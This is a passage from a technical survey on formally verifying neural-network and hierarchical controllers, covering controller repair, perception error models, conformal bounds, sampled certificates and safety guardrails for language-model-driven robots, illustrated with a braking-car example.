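When a proof fails, the designer can first try tighter bounds or smaller pieces, because the system may still be safe. If the proof used a certificate, the certificate may be wrong even though the controller is safe. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* addresses this case, but it assumes that the controller is Lipschitz continuous, which excludes a planner whose commands jump when its selector changes modes.

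Another option is to leave the network as it is and override its unsafe actions while the car drives. Prebet and colleagues tested this with their first network, which crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when the car in front braked hard. One safeguard replaced each forbidden action with a fallback, and another chose the permitted action that the network rated highest. With either safeguard, the car did not crash in 1,000 runs. The safeguard must always run while the car drives, and the designer needs a proved condition for deciding which actions are safe.

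Retraining changes the network everywhere and may introduce new failures. The second highway network came from retraining and still had thousands of dangerous regions.

Kresse and colleagues propose changing only the parts of a controller that make the proof fail. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into a grid of cells and issue one fixed command in each cell. These controllers are trained like neural networks but run as digital circuits. The verifier can therefore look up the exact command for each cell, as it can with the rounded version of ACAS Xu.

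ReachECO computes reachable sets forwards until one contains an unsafe state or a state already known to lead to a violation whatever available action is taken. It then searches for another command at that step. If none works, it goes back one step and searches for a command that keeps the system safe for one step longer. Every state that could follow must also have a safe command.

In the cruise-and-brake example, suppose the car is still cruising at 45 metres, starts to brake at 35 metres, and crashes about 2.6 seconds later. With half-second steps, the search goes back six steps from the last state before the crash, to the state at 45 metres. This is the first state it finds where braking would have prevented the crash.

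Repairs for different failures can require different commands in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for one assignment of commands that satisfies them all and stays close to the original controller. ReachECO adds the corrections to the circuit as a patch that has no effect outside the changed cells, then resumes the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO returns as repaired is safe for the stated period. Under their assumptions, the procedure always halts, but it may report failure. It is guaranteed to find a repair only if it searches every action and there is a repair that its over-approximation can verify. They call such an exhaustive search largely aspirational.

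### Results on three tasks

| Task | Failures in simulation before repair | Changes | Time | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control, five controllers | 12% to 33% | 12.6% of states on average | 19 seconds on average | Unlimited time |
| Spacecraft docking, three controllers | 0%, 0% and 24% | 5, 0 and 3,309 cells | 15, 23 and 65 minutes | Until docked |
| Car avoiding two obstacles, one controller | None in 1,000 runs | 39 cells | 42 seconds | Until the goal, for up to 100 steps |

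In the cruise-control task, ReachECO was given only the set of unsafe states and tried full braking as its only alternative action. When Kresse and colleagues also supplied the exact set of lost states, the repair time fell to two seconds and the share of states where the command changed fell to 8.2%. Retraining with the same information also led to proofs, but it took 25 seconds for the same type of controller and changed the command in 97% of states. In this task, the repaired controllers were safer than the originals and also earned higher rewards.

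This task is much easier than real traffic because the vehicle in front holds its speed and the model allows relative accelerations of up to 100 metres per second squared, about ten times gravity.

For docking, the starting region extends from 70 to 120 metres along each axis, much farther out than in the study by Mandal and colleagues. The proof also covers the motion between control steps. The computed sets needed more than 850 steps to all reach the dock. This result does not settle the competition's unsolved docking benchmark, because Kresse and colleagues trained their own controllers and obtained no proof for the competition's network.

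A repair can be hard to interpret, as the obstacle-avoiding car shows. The original controller had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, yet the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. Some of the cells the repair changed lie where the simulated car almost never went. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that the repair may have removed a rare danger or only compensated for loose bounds.

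### Finding the fault in a hierarchy

A controller that is constant on cells resembles a planner that switches modes, because each cell acts like a mode with a fixed command. The verifier therefore splits its sets at the cell boundaries and merges pieces that end up in the same cell. If a merged piece fails, the verifier repeats the step without merging to check whether the failure is real.

ReachECO still repairs only one controller, which chooses its command from the current state at every step. In a hierarchical planner, there may be several ways to prevent the same collision. In the cruise-and-brake example, the designer could change the selector so that it picks "brake" at 45 metres, change the cruise planner so that it slows down whenever the gap is short, or change the handover by running the selector more often. If the selector ran every 0.2 seconds, the car would be 41 metres away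 at its next run and could still stop.

These remedies affect different parts of the proof. Changing the cruise planner requires a new proof for that mode, even for states where the planner was already safe. Changing the selector leaves the low-level planners untouched but may start one of them outside its pre-region, where its proof does not apply. More frequent triggers change the closed loop everywhere and give sensor errors more chances to reverse a decision.

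The backward search would also have to follow the hierarchy. Between triggers, it could change only the active planner's commands, because the selector does not run. To change the mode, it would have to go back to the last trigger and then check the new planner over the whole interval up to the next trigger. The constraint solver would have to choose a mode for each cell of the selector and a command for each cell of every planner. With three planners on the same grid, there would be four tables to repair instead of one.

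The search could find more than one set of changes that makes the system provably safe, and the proof alone would not identify which component was at fault. A designer who has written down a pre-region for each planner can work this out. If the cruise planner's specification requires a gap of at least 50 metres at 20 metres per second, the selector is at fault for choosing that planner at a gap of 45 metres. If the specification guarantees safe driving from any gap above 40 metres, the planner is at fault. Without pre-regions, the choice depends on which change is smallest, easiest to verify again, or least harmful to normal driving.

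## Modes inferred from sensors, and guarantees that hold with a probability

In the cruise-and-brake example, the selector receives the exact distance to the vehicle ahead. A real car has to estimate that distance from a camera image or a laser scan, so a verifier must work out which images or scans each state could produce before it can find the possible modes. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes this as a central difficulty, because no formula gives the image of a complex scene from the plant's state.

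A wrong reading can also do more damage in a selector than in an ordinary controller, because the chosen mode stays active until the next trigger. At 20 metres per second, a selector that reads 60 metres when the true distance is 45 metres would choose "cruise", and by the next trigger the car could no longer stop in time. Some selectors reuse their own estimates. The robot controller in *SwitchVLA* (2025) chooses whether to continue, undo its last actions or move on to a new goal. Its inputs include the camera image and its own previous estimate of whether the robot is touching something, so one wrong estimate can affect later choices.

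A controller that infers its mode from sensors can infer the wrong one. Researchers either assume that the controller knows its mode, model the sensor and bound its readings, or measure how often perception is wrong and use that rate to compute a probability of failure.

### Bounding what the sensor can return

*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) builds the sensor model from two parts. A canonical model gives the image or scan that a perfect sensor would return in each state, and a noise model, trained on data, distorts it. Verisig then propagates a set of states through the sensor model, the controller and the plant.

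For Mountain Car, one trained network turns the car's position into a 20-by-30-pixel picture, and two more blur the picture or change its contrast. Verisig proved that the car gets up the hill for a range of starting positions and noise levels. Each proof covered a small piece of that range and took 13 to 17 hours on average.

The F1/10 car is harder because a reflective surface can make a laser reading jump to its maximum, which a continuous network cannot reproduce exactly. Waite and colleagues therefore trained a classifier that decides, for each of the 21 rays, whether a reflection has corrupted it. If both outputs are possible, the verifier follows both, as it would with two possible modes. These proofs averaged 6.9 branches, compared with 1.0 to 1.4 for Mountain Car. They show that the car, with the help of another network that filters out the noise, gets safely round one right turn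 from a narrow band of starting positions.

The proof is only as reliable as the noise model. The verified noise model labelled every ray correctly in 87% of the recorded scans, measured on the same 115 runs used to train it. Without the filter, the verified controller was safe in 90% of real runs and 92% of simulated ones, but another controller was safe in none of the real runs and 29% of the simulated ones. The classifier also gives a single answer for each state, so the proof does not cover a surface that reflects only on some days.

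### Counting errors in each scenario

This approach becomes impractical when the perception network is large. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, treat the sensor and the network as a single box and count its errors. They divide the plant's states into a finite number of cells and collect sensor readings from each cell under each environment condition, such as bright or dark light. If the network reports y for C(s, y) of the readings from cell s, the model assumes that it will report y in that cell with probability

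α(s)(y) = C(s, y) / Σ C(s, y′), summed over all possible reports y′.

The controller and the plant are known, so these probabilities determine the chance of moving from any cell to any other in one time step. The closed loop becomes a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The method only runs the network, so the network can be any size.

A scenario is a fixed number of time steps under one condition. Watson and colleagues summarize it with a matrix A and a vector b. A(s, s′) is the probability that a system starting in s ends the scenario in s′ without having failed, and b(s) is the probability that it fails during the scenario. The summary of two successive scenarios is (A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂), because the system can fail in the first or survive it and fail in the second.

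Their small example has two states. From s₁, the system fails with probability 0.2, ends in s₁ with probability 0.6 and ends in s₂ with probability 0.2. From s₂, the corresponding probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. If the scenario runs twice in a row, starting from s₁, the system fails with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

When the order of the scenarios is unknown, they use an induction like the one for the racing car's track segments, but with a set φ of probability distributions in place of the pre-region. Suppose that, starting from any distribution in φ, every kind of scenario fails with probability at most ε, and the distribution over the surviving states is also in φ. Then the probability of a failure in a sequence of k scenarios, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

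In the example, φ can contain every distribution that gives neither state a probability above 0.7. The highest failure probability is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.17, so the bound for ten scenarios is 84%. (Watson and colleagues give ε = 0.15 for this φ, which is slightly too low.)

### Taxiing in bright and dark light

TaxiNet is a 24-layer network for an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. It uses a photograph to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. Watson and colleagues divided these estimates into five positions and three headings. The aircraft fails if it strays more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

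TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. When the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet classified 499 dark images correctly and 621 as showing a turn to one side.

The table gives the worst-case probability of failure over two scenarios of 20 time steps each. The probability that the aircraft starts on the centreline and pointing straight ahead is at least 0.9.

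| Light | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The last row uses one set of error rates for all images, as if the light changed at random at every time step. The resulting risk is ten times that of taxiing in bright light and little more than half that of taxiing in the dark. Real darkness lasts from one time step to the next, so the errors it causes occur close together.

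The Markov chain has the same weakness within each scenario. Watson and colleagues assume that the condition and the cell alone determine the distribution of errors, so the chain draws a new error at every time step, although two photographs taken moments apart may show the same misleading shadow. Suppose the selector in the braking example runs every 0.1 seconds and misreads the distance 10% of the time. From 45 metres, the car crashes only if the selector chooses "cruise" three times in a row, at 45, 43 and 41 metres. The probability is 0.1% if the errors are independent, but it can be as high as 10% if they occur together, for example because low sun spoils all three readings.

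If bright and dark scenarios can follow each other in any order, their rule holds with ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 52% for two scenarios and 97% for ten. They acknowledge that these bounds are not tight, but the calculations are fast. Summarizing both scenarios took 80 seconds on a laptop, and the summaries work for any sequence. The standard tool PRISM needed 482 seconds for one sequence of 64 bright scenarios.

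### A racing car that always knows its mode

The scenarios for the F1Tenth car, also called the F1/10, are left turns, right turns and straights. The car moves on a grid with eight possible headings, and a network estimates its state from 21 simulated laser distances. The car fails if it hits a wall or does not finish a segment within 30 time steps.

If the car starts near the middle and faces forwards with a probability of at least 0.9, it never fails on four straights. It fails with a probability of up to 6.9% on four right turns and 33.8% on four left turns. The limit rises to 51.4% for a right turn, two straights and a left turn, so the risk of a left turn seems to depend heavily on how the car enters it. For segments in any order, ε is 0.74, which is too high to be useful, but it falls to 0.13 if the track has no left turns. Watson and colleagues advise caution about these numbers because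 the model is coarse.

The controller also receives the kind of segment, and this information is always correct. Watson and colleagues call this a perfect mode predictor. They therefore measure errors in the car's estimated position but assume none in its mode.

Assuming a perfect predictor removes the hardest part of verifying a learned selector. The selector that Ivanov and colleagues verified in 2021 could misclassify a turn as a straight. Under this assumption, the car always uses the right planner for the segment and detects when the segment ends. The model also fixes the time of each handover, so a car that finishes a segment early stands still until the 30 time steps are over.

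The method could include a learned selector by adding the selected mode to the state and counting the selector's errors too. With three kinds of segment, there would be nine combinations of true and selected mode. But while the corner is out of sensor range, the selector will probably make the same mistake at every step. A Markov chain that draws a new prediction at each step would let the selector recover too soon, so the model would also have to record how long a mistake has lasted.

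### From one decision to a whole drive

Conformal prediction uses measured errors to bound the next one. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, recommend it for learned systems because it needs no assumptions about the network or the shape of the error distribution. But it requires the measured errors and the new one to be independent draws from the same distribution, or at least exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information.

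Suppose engineers carry out 99 test drives and record, at one decision in each drive, by how much the car overestimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. They want a bound that fails with a probability of at most δ = 5%. With K errors, the rule is to take the p-th smallest, where

p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95,

and the brackets mean rounding up. If the 95th smallest error is 1.8 metres, the error in a new drive is at most 1.8 metres with a probability of at least 95%. This works because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. At 20 metres per second, the selector can then allow for the error by choosing "cruise" only when it reads at least 51.8 metres instead of 50.

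A smaller δ requires more data, because K must be at least (1 − δ)/δ. For δ = 1%, the minimum is 99 drives, and with exactly 99 the bound is the largest error among them.

This bound applies to one decision. If a planner makes 20 decisions and each bound has a 1% probability of failing, the union bound adds these to give 20% for at least one failure. If the failures were independent, the exact figure would be 18.2%, so the union bound is only slightly loose here. For 100 decisions it reaches 100% and is useless. To keep the total for 20 decisions at 1%, each bound may have only a 0.05% probability of failing, which requires at least 1,999 test drives.

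A better method is to score each test drive by the largest of its 20 errors and apply the rule to those scores. With 99 drives, the engineers get one bound that covers all 20 decisions with a probability of at least 99%, whether or not errors within a drive are related. This requires a larger safety margin. Lindemann and colleagues use this method for a robot that has to visit two places whose locations it knows only from noisy sensors. The score is the larger of the two sensor errors, so a single 95% guarantee covers both visits. Over 500 repetitions with each of three sample sizes, the bound held in 94.7% to 96.3% of cases.

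The sensor errors in that example do not depend on what the robot does, but in a hierarchical planner they usually do, because a car that brakes earlier will be in a different place at the next trigger and receive different images. Adding the 1.8-metre margin therefore changes the distribution that the test drives sampled. Strictly, the engineers would have to repeat the drives with the margin in place.

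The 95% is also an average over all the sets of test drives the engineers might have collected. With 99 drives, the actual reliability of a particular bound varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. Some methods therefore give two numbers, a failure probability and the confidence that it holds for the samples drawn.

### Regions certified by sampled flights

*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee of this form for a simulated drone race. A single learned policy tries to overtake another drone safely on the way to a gate, and a switching rule determines when to rely on it. The 12-dimensional state consists of the position and velocity of both drones. The paper calls the method hierarchical because it has several levels of certification, but the method does not choose between behaviours such as yielding and proceeding.

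To build the global certificate, the method samples pairs of neighbouring starting states, simulates a flight from each with the same commands, and records how far apart the two flights drift at each time step. It then certifies a starting state if a simulated flight from it reaches the target safely, with a margin larger than the possible drift.

If the drone is outside this region, the method looks for a local certificate during the flight. It places a ball around the nearest point on the region's boundary and simulates flights from 158 random states in the ball. If any flight fails, it shrinks the ball to exclude the failure and tries again with new samples. If the drone is in neither the original region nor the certified ball, a model-based controller takes over and steers it towards the nearer of the two.

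For the global certificate, the stated guarantee is

P_samples( P_state(certified but unsafe) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − β,

with ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001. With 99.9% confidence in the samples, a randomly drawn state has at most a 10% chance of being unsafe and yet certified. This is weak for a safety guarantee, and the 10% refers to all sampled states. If the certified region contained only a fifth of them, up to half of that region could be unsafe.

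The formula N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d) gives the number of samples, where d is the number of quantities fitted to them. With d = 1, the result is 158. But the proof has a gap similar to the problem of 20 decisions. The method bounds the drift separately at each of about 30 time steps, while a safe flight requires all those bounds to hold together. Fitting 30 bounds means d = 30, so 158 samples support only ε ≈ 0.47. Reaching the stated ε of 10% would take about 740 samples.

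The local certificate is sounder. If more than 10% of a ball were unsafe, the chance that all 158 flights succeed would be below one in ten million. Smith and colleagues leave the repeated shrinking out of their proof, but a few repetitions hardly matter when the chance is this small. They also note that both certificates apply to states drawn at random by the sampling procedure, not to the states the drone visits during a race.

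In simulations from 500 starting states, the combined system succeeded more often than any alternative, including the learned policy alone and versions of the model-based controller alone. In a separate timing test of 50 flights, the fallback was active in 38% of the steps, and the full calculation took 126 milliseconds on average, longer than the 100-millisecond control step.

Smith and colleagues do not prove that switching between levels is safe, and they give no safety guarantee for the fallback. The drone can recover only if it can still reach a certified region, and nothing ensures that it can, or that it will avoid a collision on the way. The certificates also assume that the learned policy flies the drone to the target without interruption. But the drone may leave the certified region on the way, and the rule would then switch to the fallback. The rule has no dwell time or hysteresis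 to stop it from switching back and forth.

### Language models that choose among skills

In many recent robots, the selector is a language or vision-language model that turns an instruction into a sequence of skills, such as going to a room or inspecting an object. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, acknowledges that this approach gains flexibility but loses the formal guarantees of classical predictive control. Watson and colleagues note that network verification works only for networks of modest size, and language models are far larger. Formal work has therefore concentrated on the layers around the model.

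One option is to check the plan before the robot moves. RoboGuard, the system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), tests a proposed sequence of actions against rules in linear temporal logic. This check covers only the actions listed in the plan. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plan whose only action is "go to the hall", which passes even if the route leads through a forbidden construction area.

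GARV adds a map and an action contract that lists every route the robot may take for each action. It then searches all combinations of location, progress through the plan and state of the safety rule. If no combination breaks the rule, every route in the contract is safe. Otherwise GARV returns a dangerous route and, if the robot can be told which way to go, looks for the shortest safe one.

In 12 test cases with a hidden hazard, the ordinary check accepted the plan and GARV detected the hazard. In 14 further cases with plans from a language model, GARV found two more such errors, and five cases produced no verdict because of interface faults. The theorem depends on the map and on a contract that covers everything the robot might do. Das and colleagues did not test a physical robot or prove that a motion controller satisfies its contract. The contract's role is similar to that of the racing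 car's pre-regions and post-regions, but without the proof of the mode condition.

*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) also verifies the discrete layer. It checks behaviour trees, diagrams that determine the order of skills and the response when one fails. In *BT-Agent* (2026), a language model can call only skills that developers have written as such trees, and each physical skill rechecks its guards at every update. Developers can review this logic without predicting the language model's choices, but the robot's physical response still depends on the guards and on how well the controller stops it.

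Another option is to verify a small network that chooses the robot's action using output from a large model. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), this network receives a bounded vector z from the large model, along with safety sensor readings s. The goal is to prove that whenever s lies in a given region, the network does not choose an action that is unsafe there. Because z is bounded, a verifier can cover every value the large model might send. The proof covers a single decision, so it does not by itself show that the robot stays safe as it moves.

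Filters on the robot's motion can provide that missing part. According to *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), some systems use reachability analysis to reject plans that would leave a precomputed safe set. Others use a control barrier function h, which is at least zero in the safe states. The filter allows only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Apart from the reversed sign, h works like a barrier certificate and keeps the robot in the safe set.

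If every skill passes through the same filter with the same h, the robot stays in the safe set no matter when the language model switches skills or which skill it picks. The proof requires an accurate model of the plant, a correct estimate of its state, and at least one permitted command in every safe state. It does not show that the robot completes its task.

The filter also needs the right safe set. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a design in which language models translate safety rules into logic about once a second, and a filter enforces those limits about 100 times a second. If a translation is wrong, the filter enforces the wrong limit. A robot told to keep two metres away from people could then come within one metre of someone while the proof still holds. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) uses conformal prediction to give a probabilistic guarantee for translating instructions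 into logic.
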